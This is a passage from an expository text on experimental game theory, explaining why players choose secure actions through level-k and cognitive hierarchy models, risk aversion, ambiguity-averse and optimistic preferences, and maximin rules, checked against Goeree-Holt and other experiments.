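The predictions don't depend much on the exact average level, $\tau$. Camerer and colleagues estimated $\tau$ separately in 60 games, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Over that range, predicted reliance falls from 19 to 5 per cent in version 1 and rises from 44 to 70 per cent in version 2. It falls in version 1 because a higher average level at first only reduces the share of level-0 players, who choose at random. The highest levels begin to rely in version 1 only when fewer than 1 in 14 people are level 0, which requires an average level above 2.64.

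### Risk aversion as a rival reading

The threshold assumes that A cares only about the average payoff. A risk-averse person prefers a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average, and so needs more confidence in B before relying. Economists represent this by replacing each payoff $x$ with a utility $u(x)$ that grows more and more slowly, so that the threshold becomes

$$\frac{u(s)-u(b)}{u(g)-u(b)}$$

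Player A might therefore choose L because A doubts B's reasoning, or because A trusts it fairly well but dislikes the gamble. Berger and colleagues warn that this can mislead anyone who infers levels of reasoning from choices. In version 2, a very cautious level-3 player would look like a level-1 player.

In the reliance game, though, ordinary risk aversion has little effect. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the threshold rises only from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent in version 1 and from 57.1 to 59.7 per cent in version 2. The level-2 player in version 2, who puts r at 80 per cent, would switch from R to L only if much more risk-averse. Under constant relative risk aversion, that player would have to accept 7.42 for certain in place of a coin toss between 6.50 and 10, which averages 8.25. As risk aversion increases without limit, the player's choice rule approaches maximin.

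Berger and colleagues designed a game in which caution, in the form of maximin, favours no choice, because a player can end up with nothing whatever they choose. Each of several hundred or more people chooses an amount, for instance 100, 150 or 200, and one person drawn from those who chose the least popular amount receives it. A level-1 player chooses the highest amount, a level-2 player expects a crowd there and chooses the middle one, and higher levels choose the lowest. With an average level of 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that about 41 per cent will choose the highest amount, 33 per cent the middle and 27 per cent the lowest, against roughly a third each in equilibrium. In two large online experiments, the choices differed significantly from the equilibrium prediction and from the level-k model with any mix of levels, but not from the cognitive hierarchy prediction. This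 is good evidence for the mix of levels, but it does not show how much caution contributes in games where one action is safer than another.

### The price of security

If secure play is a best reply to doubt, it should become rarer as A gives up more by choosing it. In the reliance game, A gives up 0.25 of the good payoff in version 1 and 1.50 in version 2. *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab* (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 2011) collects earlier experiments on the game, including a replication of Beard and Beil's work with Japanese subjects and two games from *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001). The payoffs below are in dollars for Beard and Beil's work, yen for the replication and cents for Goeree and Holt's games. The thresholds and predictions are again an original calculation, with an average level of 1.5.

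| Experiment | Sure, bad and good payoffs for A | B's loss from playing l after R | Threshold for relying | Predicted share choosing L | Observed share choosing L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beard and Beil, first** | 9.75, 3, 10 | 0.25 | 96% | 89% | 66% |
| **Beard and Beil, lower sure payoff** | 7.00, 3, 10 | 0.25 | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| **Beard and Beil, costlier mistake for B** | 9.75, 3, 10 | 2.00 | 96% | 89% | 47% |
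| **Japanese replication, first** | 1450, 450, 1500 | 50 | 95% | 89% | 79% |
| **Japanese replication, lower sure payoff** | 1050, 450, 1500 | 50 | 57% | 45% | 50% |
| **Goeree and Holt, costly mistake for B** | 80, 20, 90 | 60 | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| **Goeree and Holt, cheap mistake for B** | 80, 20, 90 | 2 | 86% | 70% | 52% |

The price has the predicted effect. When Beard and Beil cut the sure payoff from 9.75 to 7.00, secure choices fell from 66 to 20 per cent, and the corresponding cut in Japan brought them down from 79 to 50 per cent. But the model predicts too much secure play in six of the seven games. (Each row has only 25 to 35 observations, so small gaps mean little.)

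The cognitive hierarchy model fails more seriously on B's side of the game. A faces the same payoffs in both of Goeree and Holt's games, and the model makes the same prediction for both, because it assumes that level-0 Bs err at random, whatever an error costs them, and that nobody else errs. Yet secure choices rose from 16 to 52 per cent when a mistake cost B 2 cents instead of 60. The As seem to have thought that people make mistakes more often when they cost less, which is the assumption behind quantal response equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues considered adding such errors to the model and found that they generally improved the fit only a little, but the reliance game looks like an exception. The effect did not appear in Hanaki and colleagues' games, where raising B's stake from 0.25 to 1.50 made Bs more reliable but did not make As more willing to rely on them.

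What a player gives up by choosing the secure action also matters when that action is the equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a number of cents between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant pays the lower one a penalty. Claiming 180 guarantees 180, the highest payoff a player can guarantee, and is the only equilibrium whether the penalty is 5 or 180. Suppose a player thinks that the opponent will claim either 180 or 300. Claiming 300 beats claiming 180 if the chance of 300 is greater than the penalty divided by 120. That is about 4 per cent when the penalty is 5, and impossible when it is 180. Goeree and Holt had 50 students play both versions once. Close to 80 per cent claimed 180 under the large penalty, and about as many claimed 300 under the small one.

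Secure play should be more common when a player has to rely on more people. Camerer and colleagues analyse a game in which each member of a group can take a sure payoff $x$, or take a risk that pays 1 if everyone else takes it too and 0 otherwise. A level-1 player assumes that others choose at random, so with one opponent they take the risk if $x$ is below one half. With two opponents, the chance that both take the risk is one quarter, so $x$ has to be below one quarter. Higher-level players make the same choice as level-1 players. With $x$ at 0.4 and an average level of 1.5, the model predicts that 89 per cent of players will take the risk in pairs but only 11 per cent in groups of three. In experiments, larger groups end up at the safe outcome more often.

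### Predictable and sophisticated opponents

If A is certain that B will play r, for instance because B is a computer that always does, the threshold is met in every version and A should rely on B. If A still plays L, the reason must be something other than doubt about what B will do.

A should also rely more on opponents known to be sophisticated. Camerer and colleagues used guessing games to estimate an average level of 1.0 among a group of chief executives and 3.7 among game theorists. If game theorists played version 1 with each other, everyone from level 4 upwards would rely, and predicted reliance would rise from 11 to 52 per cent.

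This last prediction requires that A's level reflects a belief about B, not a limit on A's own reasoning. News that B is a game theorist should change A's choice if A doubts B's reasoning, but not if A can't do the reasoning. Crawford and colleagues suspect that levels mostly reflect beliefs. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, build a model that separates beliefs from reasoning limits, and argue that experimenters can interpret the levels they estimate as beliefs about opponents.

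### Who is level 0?

All of these predictions start from a level-0 player whose behaviour the theorist chooses. Camerer and colleagues call uniform randomness a "placeholder assumption", and other modellers replace it when it doesn't suit the game. Crawford and colleagues describe versions in which level 0 favours eye-catching labels or takes messages literally. Liu and Ziegler show that if a model leaves level 0 open and requires only that players believe their opponents to be of lower levels, it can predict any action that is a best reply to some belief, even for players of high levels. In the reliance game, such a model can predict either L or R.

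A plausible alternative to randomness shows how much is at stake. Berger and colleagues suggest that maximin may be a more natural starting point than a coin toss in hard games. They point out that it matches the majority choice in ten of twelve games from a well-known early experiment. Put this into the reliance game and a level-0 A plays L. B's worst payoff is 3 from either action, so a level-0 B is indifferent. A level-1 B expects L and is indifferent too. If indifferent Bs toss coins, r never has more than an even chance at any level, and all As choose L in both versions. Predicted reliance in version 2 drops from 55 per cent to zero, though half of the real As relied. (If indifferent Bs above level 0 pick r because it can't hurt them, the higher levels rely in version 2 as before.)

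The usual reply is that level 0 only represents what level-1 players believe about others, and experimenters can elicit those beliefs. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, put 72 students into two-person teams. Each student suggested a decision and wrote a message to persuade the teammate, and research assistants used the messages to identify the starting point of the student's reasoning. In the guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average, 35 students revealed what they expected unstrategic players to guess, which was 58 on average. Eleven students seemed to be unstrategic themselves, and their suggestions averaged 50. The two distributions did not differ significantly, and the unstrategic students' suggestions were compatible with uniform randomness, so level 0 describes unstrategic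 play fairly well in that game.

It did worse in a second game, which bears more directly on security. Ten boxes in a row contain, from left to right, the numbers 19 down to 11 and then 20. Two players each pick a box and receive its number, plus 20 more if their box is immediately to the left of their opponent's. Theorists normally assume that a level-0 player takes the 20, so a level-1 player should pick the 11 beside it and collect 31. By the same reasoning, a level-9 player should pick the leftmost box, 19. But 47 of the 72 students suggested 19 or 20, and 34 of those 47 wrote about securing a safe payoff.

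Wang and colleagues point out that there is less of a puzzle if one uses the choices that level-0 students actually made. Only 39 per cent of them picked 20. The best reply to that spread is 19, and the best reply to 19 is 20, so levels 1 and 2 would account for the popular choices. But the other students didn't expect that spread. Their stated beliefs put 70 per cent of the weight on 20, and with that belief the 11 box averages at least 25, well above the guaranteed 20. So the measured beliefs don't explain most of the safe choices in this game, and many students may simply have looked for a good number they were sure to get.

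In the reliance game it matters less whether level 0 is random, because A only needs to know how often B will play l. In Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's version 1 data, l made up 19 per cent of Bs' choices over ten rounds, more than the 11 per cent that the cognitive hierarchy model predicts. Of the 30 Bs, 12 never played l and the other 18 played it between one and seven times each, so the mistakes didn't come from a separate group who chose at random. A's doubt was therefore reasonable, even if the model describes careless Bs wrongly.

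The two predictions also differ in how much they depend on how careless people are assumed to play. In version 1, with an average level of 1.5, everyone above level 0 chooses L as long as careless Bs play l more than 16 per cent of the time. In version 2, a level-1 A prefers L by only 0.25. If level-1 players think careless people play l 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, they switch to R. They make up a third of the population, so predicted reliance rises from 55 to 89 per cent.

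## Secure actions as a response to opponents whose behaviour has no known odds

To choose well in version 1 of the reliance game, player A has to judge whether the chance of r is above or below 96.4 per cent. A may have no idea, because B is a stranger, neither of them has played the game before, and A has no record of what other Bs did. Economists use the term ambiguity for uncertainty to which a person attaches no single set of probabilities. If A takes the sure payoff because the odds are unknown, A isn't best-replying to a belief about B.

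In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known demonstration that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix whichever colour wins, and no probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can justify both preferences. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn. Preferring it when black wins implies the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to one.

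Eichberger and Kelsey (2008), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, argue that an opponent in a game played only once resembles the unknown urn, because human behaviour is hard to predict and players have had no time to learn how others play.

### Judging each action by its worst odds

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989. The player considers a whole set $P$ of probabilities possible, works out the average payoff of each action under every one of them, and keeps the lowest. The player then takes the action whose lowest average is highest:

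$$\max_{s_i}\ \min_{p \in P}\ \mathbf{E}_p\, u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

This rule is maxmin expected utility. Mass (2018), in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, describes it as playing a zero-sum game against an adversary who picks the odds. The player maximises expected payoff if $P$ contains a single probability, and chooses by maximin if $P$ contains every probability.

Suppose A thinks the chance that B plays r is between 90 and 100 per cent. In version 1, the average payoff from R could be as low as 9.30, so A chooses L for a sure 9.75. In version 2, the lowest average from R is 9.65, which is better than the sure 8.50 from L, so A chooses R and relies on B. If the range is 50 to 100 per cent, R can average as little as 8.25 in version 2, and A chooses L there too.

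In each of these cases, A acts exactly like someone who is certain that r has the lowest chance in the range. L pays the same whatever B does, so only R has a worst case. The reliance game therefore can't distinguish an A who doesn't know the odds from an A who is sure they are poor. Guarino and Ziegler (2021), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Strategic Interactions under Ignorance*, give a game that can. The table shows one player's payoffs:

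| Own action | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 3 |

Middle isn't a best reply to any belief, because the better of Top and Bottom averages at least 1.5 whatever chance a player gives to Left. But if the player thinks the chance of Left could be anything from 25 to 75 per cent, the lowest average is 0.75 for Top and for Bottom, and 1 for Middle. A player who compares these lowest averages chooses Middle, unless they notice that tossing a coin between Top and Bottom averages 1.5 against either action. If many people chose Middle, that would count against every account in which players best-reply to a belief, including the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. It wouldn't prove that they chose it because the odds were unknown, since someone who just looked for the best guaranteed payoff would choose Middle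 too.

### A belief with extra weight on the extremes

Maxmin expected utility makes everyone a pessimist. In experiments on individual choices, most people are cautious when the odds are unknown, but a minority lean the other way. Many people will also take a long shot at a high payoff and yet refuse a small chance of a bad one. Eichberger and Kelsey therefore use a model that Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant developed, in which the player has a belief $\pi$ about the opponent but trusts it only partly. The value of an action $s_i$ is

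$$V(s_i) = \delta\left[\alpha \max_{s_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) + (1-\alpha)\min_{s_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})\right] + (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{E}_\pi u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

The weight $\delta$ measures how ambiguous the situation seems to the player, and $\alpha$ measures optimism. When $\delta$ is 0, the player trusts the belief completely and maximises expected payoff. When $\delta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0, the player ignores the belief and chooses by maximin. When both are 1, the player chooses the action that could yield the highest payoff in the table, a rule known as maxmax. When $\alpha$ is 0 and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, the model is equivalent to maxmin expected utility over a particular set of probabilities. If the belief is that B will certainly play r and $\delta$ is 10 per cent, that set runs from a 90 to a 100 per cent chance of r.

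Suppose A believes that B will play r but is fully pessimistic about being wrong. In version 1, R is worth $10 - 7\delta$, so A relies only if $\delta$ is at most 3.6 per cent. In version 2, R is worth $10 - 3.5\delta$, and the limit is 42.9 per cent. If A is somewhat optimistic, the same limits apply to $\delta(1-\alpha)$, the weight A puts on the worst case.

Eichberger and Kelsey take plausible values from an experiment on financial choices by Kilka and Weber, who estimate $\delta$ at 0.41 to 0.61 and $\alpha$ at 0.40 to 0.62. The weight on the worst case is then between 16 and 37 per cent, well above the limit in version 1 and below the limit in version 2, so every A should choose L in version 1 and R in version 2. In Hanaki and colleagues' first round, 77 per cent of As chose L in version 1, but only half chose R in version 2. An A who correctly puts the chance of r at about 81 per cent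 would still choose R in version 2, except at the most pessimistic end of the estimates.

In what Eichberger and Kelsey call an equilibrium under ambiguity, each player expects the other to choose a best reply but doesn't fully trust that expectation. In version 1, the result is L with r. If A plays L, as B expects, l and r pay B the same. But if B is even slightly optimistic, B gives some weight to A playing R, in which case r pays more, so B chooses r. A expects r but plays L anyway. Both expectations are correct, yet this isn't a Nash equilibrium, because A would switch to R if A fully trusted that B would play r.

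### Which worst case counts

So far the worst case has included anything the opponent could physically do. Mass thinks a player should first rule out actions that no rational opponent would take, and only then apply maxmin expected utility. In her example, the column player always gets 9 from Y and 0 from Z. The table gives the row player's payoffs:

| Row player's action | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Lowest | Lowest without Z |
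|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **C** | 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **D** | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The row player's maximin action is C, which guarantees 4. But C is attractive only because it protects against Z, which no rational column player would choose. Once the row player rules out Z, C does worse than B against both remaining columns. The highest guarantee is now 6, from D. (Mass recommends B, but B guarantees only 5.)

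In the reliance game, Mass's first step changes nothing, because a rational B who is certain of L may play l. But if the experimenter pays B 3.10 instead of 3.00 for playing r after L, r becomes strictly dominant. An A who follows Mass's rule can then ignore l and relies on B in both versions. In Eichberger and Kelsey's model, A still chooses L in version 1, because the worst case includes an irrational B. This ten-cent increase would therefore distinguish people who doubt only which rational action B will take from people who also doubt B's rationality.

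Guarino and Ziegler examine players who are all pessimists and all know it. Each player considers some of the opponent's actions possible and picks the action with the best worst case against them. Players rule out any action that a pessimist would never choose, any that a pessimist facing pessimists would never choose, and so on. Guarino and Ziegler call the remaining actions Wald rationalizable, after the statistician Abraham Wald. In the reliance game, both L and R remain, since A relies if only r seems possible but not if l also seems possible. With the extra ten cents for B, only R remains.

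Assuming that players are pessimists generally rules out fewer actions than assuming that they are optimists. Guarino and Ziegler prove that every action that survives when all players are optimists also survives when all are pessimists. In *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Dominiak and Schipper (2019) use a model where beliefs are weights that needn't add up to one. They similarly find that common belief in ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of actions that players can justify, while common belief in a liking for ambiguity shrinks it. An optimist judges an action by its best case, so the optimist's choice is always a best reply to some single action of the opponent. A pessimist can also justify actions like Middle, which are not best replies to anything.

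### Goeree and Holt's games

Researchers have tested the ambiguity account mainly against Goeree and Holt's experiments. Twenty-five pairs of students played each version of a game once, so they could not learn how others played it. For each game, Goeree and Holt found a version in which behaviour fitted Nash equilibrium, then changed a payoff. The change should have either left the equilibrium the same or affected it differently from how it affected behaviour.

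One game has a safe action that belongs to no equilibrium. David Kreps devised it, and the payoffs here are in cents, with the share of players choosing each action in brackets:

| | Left (26%) | Middle (8%) | Non-Nash (68%) | Right (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top (68%)** | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| **Bottom (32%)** | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

Top with Left and Bottom with Right are equilibria, and there is also a mixed equilibrium in which the column player uses Left and Middle. Non-Nash guarantees 30 cents, while the other columns offer at most 20 cents more and risk a loss of a dollar or more. About two thirds of the column players chose Non-Nash. (The printed column shares add up to 102 per cent. With 25 column players, the figure for Left was probably 24 per cent.) Aversion to losses doesn't explain this choice, because 64 per cent still chose Non-Nash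 when Goeree and Holt added 300 cents to every payoff so that nobody could lose money.

Eichberger and Kelsey explain the column players' choice by pessimism. Non-Nash is best whatever the column player expects, as long as the weight on the worst case is at least 10.3 per cent, and their range for that weight starts at 16 per cent. They explain the row players' choice by optimism about Top's best case, which is 200 if the column player chooses Left. A row player who expects Non-Nash should choose Bottom and get 30, but 68 per cent chose Top.

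Ordinary beliefs explain these choices equally well. Non-Nash is the best reply for any column player who thinks the chance of Top is between 3.4 and 89.7 per cent. Against the row players' actual choices, Non-Nash paid 30 cents, while Left lost 46 cents on average and Middle lost about one. Top was also the better choice for row players, averaging about 55 cents against 21 for Bottom, because a quarter of column players chose Left. Raising the payoffs for the Bottom-Right outcome to 350 and 400 led 96 per cent of row players to choose Bottom and 84 per cent of column players to choose Right, so people gave up the guarantee when the alternative was good enough.

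In a version of matching pennies, the row player gets 80 cents for Top with Left or Bottom with Right and 40 otherwise, and the column player gets the reverse. Goeree and Holt changed only the row player's payoff for Top with Left. The maximin column is an original calculation:

| Row player's payoff for Top and Left | Equilibrium chance of Top | Maximin chance of Top | Row players choosing Top | Column players choosing Left |
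|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 50% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| **320** | 50% | 12.5% | 96% | 16% |
| **44** | 50% | 91% | 8% | 80% |

When the payoff changed, the row players moved in the opposite direction from the maximin mix. These games are unprofitable, meaning the security level equals the equilibrium payoff (75 cents in the 320 version), so the case for maximin should be strongest here. Eichberger and Kelsey again explain this by optimism. Both actions have the same worst payoff, 40, so pessimism doesn't favour either. Within the estimated range, an optimist chooses Top for the 320, whatever she thinks the column player will do.

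Optimism also matters in a coordination game. Each player gets 90 if both choose L, 180 if both choose H, and nothing if one chooses L and the other H. The column player can also choose a secure option, S, which always pays 40. No belief about the row player's choice justifies S, because the better of L and H always has an expected payoff of at least 60. At most 16 per cent of column players chose S, and at most 24 per cent did in a second version that paid the row player 400 instead of 0 when the row player chose L and the column player chose S. That change raised the share of row players choosing L from 4 to 36 per cent. A row player who rules out irrational actions, as Mass recommends, would ignore the 400, so at least a third of row players either didn't rule out S or expected the column player to think they might not have.

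In the minimum-effort game, each of two players picks a whole number from 110 to 170 and receives the lower of the two numbers minus $c$ times their own. If $c$ is below 1, every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium. The secure, or maximin, action is always 110. Choosing 170 instead risks 6 to gain 54 when $c$ is 0.1, and risks 54 to gain 6 when $c$ is 0.9. About 60 per cent of students chose efforts in the top group, around 165, when $c$ was 0.1, and half chose efforts in the bottom group, around 115, when it was 0.9. So most students chose high efforts when the secure action meant giving up a large possible gain, and they moved towards the secure action only when high efforts risked a large loss.

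To explain this, Eichberger and Kelsey start from two players who expect equal efforts. Raising one's own effort by a unit is beneficial only if the other player's effort turns out higher, and the weight on that possibility is $\alpha\delta$. If $\alpha\delta$ is greater than $c$, both players choose the highest effort. Lowering effort by a unit saves $c$ but brings a loss unless the other player's effort is lower, so if $c$ is greater than $1-\delta(1-\alpha)$, both choose the lowest effort. With the estimated parameters, $\alpha\delta$ is at least 0.16 and $1-\delta(1-\alpha)$ is at most 0.85, so the predictions are correct for both costs.

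### The traveler's dilemma

In Kaushik Basu's story of the traveler's dilemma, an airline loses two identical antiques and asks the owners to submit separate claims. If claims must be between 180 and 300 cents, 180 is the only one that survives repeated reasoning about rational opponents. Nobody should claim 300, because 299 always does at least as well, and better against 300. If nobody claims 300, then 299 is no longer worth claiming either, and the same reasoning rules out every other claim above 180. Since 180 is also the secure claim, a cautious player, an equilibrium player and anyone who thinks it common knowledge that players are rational should all choose it.

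Yet most of Goeree and Holt's students avoided the secure claim of 180 cents when the penalty was 5 cents. The average claim was then 280, against 201 when the penalty was 180. A rule of taking the highest guaranteed payoff can't explain the difference, because 180 is the secure claim in both versions. But a player who claims more can end up with 175 when the penalty is 5, and with nothing when it is 180.

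Pessimism gives a player who expects a claim of 180 no reason to claim more, so Eichberger and Kelsey again need optimism. Suppose a player expects the opponent to claim 180. Claiming 299 instead of 180 gains 119 in the best case and costs the penalty $R$ otherwise, so it is worth doing if

$$\alpha\delta > \frac{R}{119 + R}$$

The threshold is 4 per cent when the penalty $R$ is 5 and 60 per cent when $R$ is 180. Estimates of $\alpha\delta$ range from 16 to 38 per cent, so nobody should claim 180 under the small penalty, and everyone should under the large one. The paper's account of which high claims players make is less reliable. It has players mixing between 299 and one lower claim, but with the values in the paper's example, the formula gives the lower claim a probability of 1.18.

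Goeree and Holt had worked on an earlier experiment in which different groups played the game repeatedly, with claims between 80 and 200 and a range of penalties. The threshold is the same as before, because the highest sensible claim is again 119 above the lowest. The thresholds in this table are an original calculation:

| Penalty | Weight on the best case needed to leave the secure claim | Average claim in the last three rounds |
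|---|---|---|
| **5** | 4% | 195 |
| **10** | 8% | 186 |
| **20** | 14% | 119 |
| **25** | 17% | 138 |
| **50** | 30% | 85 |
| **80** | 40% | 81 |

With the average estimate of 26 per cent for $\alpha\delta$, players should abandon the secure claim for penalties up to about 40. This fits the sharp fall in claims between penalties of 25 and 50, though the average claims at 20 and 25 are well below the maximum. The change in claims over time fits less well with the idea that ambiguity causes high claims. Eichberger and Kelsey expect ambiguity to fade as people get used to a game, but with a penalty of 5 the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth and then stayed around 190. By then, players had seen others claim about 190 and had reason to do the same even without ambiguity. Goeree and Holt found that a model in which people learn from experience and make some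 errors described the adjustment well.

### Whether the model can fit anything

In these games, pessimism explains the safe choices and optimism explains the bold ones. Because the model allows both, along with almost any belief, it's hard to think of a choice it couldn't fit. Eichberger and Kelsey reply that they don't choose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ separately for each game. One range of values, from an experiment that wasn't about games, covers four of the five games, and the coordination game has several equilibria under any theory. They think this gives their model an advantage over quantal response equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model, whose parameters have no meaning outside games. Quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of choices in any game if its errors are unrestricted.

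The answer is good as far as it goes, but the paper loosens the range when it doesn't fit. In the coordination game with the 400 payoff, it calculates that 21 per cent of row players should find H no longer worth choosing, but 36 per cent chose L. One of the paper's suggestions is that coordination games may seem more ambiguous than financial choices.

Goeree and Holt's reliance games provide a harder test. B moves after seeing A's choice, and Eichberger and Kelsey left sequential games out of their analysis, but A's decision has the same form as before. A can take 80 for certain or rely on B, which yields 90 if B chooses well and 20 if B errs. An A who expects B to choose well should rely on B only if the weight A puts on the worst case is at most 10/70, or 14.3 per cent. The estimated range for this weight starts at about 16 per cent, so the model predicts that everyone takes the sure payoff.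 But 84 per cent relied on B when an error would have cost B 60 cents.

Like the cognitive hierarchy model, the ambiguity model makes the same prediction however much an error costs B, so it fails to predict the rise in secure choices when that cost fell to 2 cents. When Goeree and Holt then multiplied the payoffs by five but kept the cost of B's error at 2 cents, 80 per cent of As took the sure payoff. A's payoffs stayed in the same proportions throughout, so a fixed attitude to unknown odds can't account for the change.

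The other games do not require ambiguity either. A level-1 player, who treats every action of the opponent as equally likely, has a definite belief and no special preference for safe actions. By an original calculation, this player chooses Non-Nash as the column player in Kreps's game and Top as the row player. In matching pennies, the level-1 row player chooses Top when it can pay 320 and Bottom when Top can pay only 44. A level-1 player chooses an effort of 164 when the cost of effort is low and 116 when it is high, and claims 290 in the traveler's dilemma with the small penalty and 180 with the large one. The prediction fails for the row players in the coordination game with the 400 payoff, where level 1 chooses L but 64 per cent chose H. In the other cases, level 1 predicts the majority's choice or something close to it, with no free parameters.

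Experimenters could get better evidence for ambiguity by separately measuring players' attitudes to unknown odds, as Eichberger and Kelsey recommend and later researchers have tried. They can also vary how predictable the opponent seems, as Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper did by offering a grandmother or a game theorist as the opponent.

*Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?* (Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau, 2021) reports an experiment in which people first ranked the possible payoffs to everyone in the game. Telling players how the others ranked them led to more equilibrium play. Even so, people were more likely to choose maxmin and maxmax strategies than Nash equilibrium strategies. This pattern would be expected if some players are pessimistic and others optimistic about unknown odds. But both strategies require only a player's own ranking of the outcomes,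 so people could have chosen them without considering what the opponent would do.

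## Secure actions chosen without thinking about the opponent

The explanations so far all assume that the player has some view of the opponent, even if it is only that the odds are unknown. But a player may have no view at all and just apply a rule to their own possible payoffs, choosing the action with the highest minimum (maximin), the highest average or the highest maximum (maxmax). Strategic uncertainty then plays no part in the choice, because the player never considers what the opponent will do.

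Di Guida and Devetag (2012), in *Feature-Based Choice and Similarity Perception in Normal-form Games*, argue that people who play an unfamiliar game only once first look for an obvious solution, such as an action whose payoffs have a high total and vary little, and start to reason strategically only if they don't find one.

### Different players, same choice

In both versions of the reliance game, L has the higher minimum and the higher average, so the maximin rule and the highest-average rule both pick it. So does a strategic player A who has enough doubt about B. Only the maxmax rule picks R. Separating these players takes a game in which their choices differ, such as this one, constructed for the purpose:

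| | Left | Centre | Right | Row player's lowest | Row player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | 5, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Middle** | 2, 7 | 9, 5 | 10, 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Bottom** | 8, 5 | 3, 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |

The maximin rule picks Top and the highest-average rule picks Middle. Maxmax also picks Middle, because it has the highest payoff, 10. A strategic row player notices that Left is the column player's best action whatever the row player does, and that Bottom is the best reply to Left. Suppose this player thinks the opponent chooses at random with probability $q$ and otherwise plays Left. Bottom then averages $8 - 4q$, Middle averages $2 + 5q$ and Top yields 5. Bottom is the best choice unless $q$ is above two thirds, in which case Middle is.

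Top isn't a best reply to any belief, because choosing Middle seven times in fifteen and Bottom otherwise averages at least 5.2 against every column. A player who chooses Top is therefore following the maximin rule, or is pessimistic about unknown odds, or dislikes risk enough to give up some average payoff. Middle is even harder to interpret, because a person who ignores the opponent and picks the action with the highest average payoff makes the same choice in every game as a level-1 player, who expects the opponent to choose at random.

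Experimental games often separate the rules poorly, even when the researchers have several rules in mind. García-Galocha, Iñarra and Iriberri (2022), in *Do Nonstrategic Considerations Matter for Behavior in Games?*, had 200 students play eleven games with three actions per player, and each student played both roles. The maximin rule predicted a different choice from equilibrium in only 18 per cent of the decisions, and a different choice from the highest-average rule in 21 per cent. (They had designed the games to answer another question.)

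### Sorting people by their choices

If each person follows one rule, with occasional mistakes, researchers can estimate how common each rule is by watching the same people play many games. *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta 2000, published in *Econometrica* in 2001) did this with 18 games and students at the University of Arizona. The students learned nothing about their opponents' choices until the end, and the experimenters paid them 40 cents a point for one game drawn at random. The analysis allowed for nine types of player, including a "pessimistic" type that follows the maximin rule.

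In one of the games, the row player gets 31 or 68 from Top, 72 or 47 from Middle and 91 or 43 from Bottom, depending on whether the opponent chooses Left or Right. The maximin rule leads to Middle, and the highest-average and maxmax rules lead to Bottom. But Right is the opponent's best action whatever the row player does, so a player who looks at the opponent's payoffs and expects Right should choose Top. In this game and its mirror image, 42 of 72 students chose Top or its equivalent.

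The statistical model gives each type a share of the population and an error rate. Its estimates, as percentages, are:

| Rule | Choices only, payoffs visible (27 students) | Choices only, payoffs hidden (45 students) | Choices and look-ups, payoffs hidden (same 45 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **Highest average** | 20, together with maxmax | 24, together with maxmax | 45 |
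| **Maxmax** | see above | see above | 2 |
| **Level 2** | 34 | 50 | 44 |
| **Highest average after ruling out the opponent's dominated actions** | 30 | 17.5 | 0 |
| **Equilibrium** | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| **All others** | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The choices alone show no sign of maximin players in either group. This is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems, because the maximin and highest-average rules differ in only 3 of the 18 games for each player. A maximin student who made a mistake or two in those games could easily be classified as another type.

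Haruvy, Stahl and Wilson (1999), in *Evidence for optimistic and pessimistic behavior in normal-form games*, looked for maximin and maxmax players more directly, in games that gave both players the same payoff table. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, they modified an earlier experiment by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson to tell these types apart, and found a few maxmax players but no maximin players. Most of the maxmax players would have been classified as sophisticated in the earlier analysis, which had no maxmax type. A study can find only the types it allows for, so the absence of maximin players is most informative in studies that tested for them.

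### Sorting people by what they look at

The rules also differ in the information they use. For 45 of the students, Costa-Gomes and colleagues hid every payoff in a box on the screen. The students could open the boxes as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and the computer recorded the order.

This helps in one two-action game where the row player gets 75 or 42 from Top and 48 or 89 from Bottom. Someone following the maximin rule can open both of Bottom's boxes, find a minimum of 48, then open the box with 42 and stop, because Top's minimum can't be higher than 42. A highest-average player needs all four of their own payoffs. A level-2 player needs all four of the opponent's payoffs to work out what a level-1 opponent would choose, and then only the two of their own that go with that choice.

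When the model includes the look-up data, the maximin share becomes 4.5 per cent, or 2 of the 45 students. Even these two are doubtful cases, because in about half of their games they didn't open all the boxes that the maximin rule requires, and the model treats their choices in those games as random.

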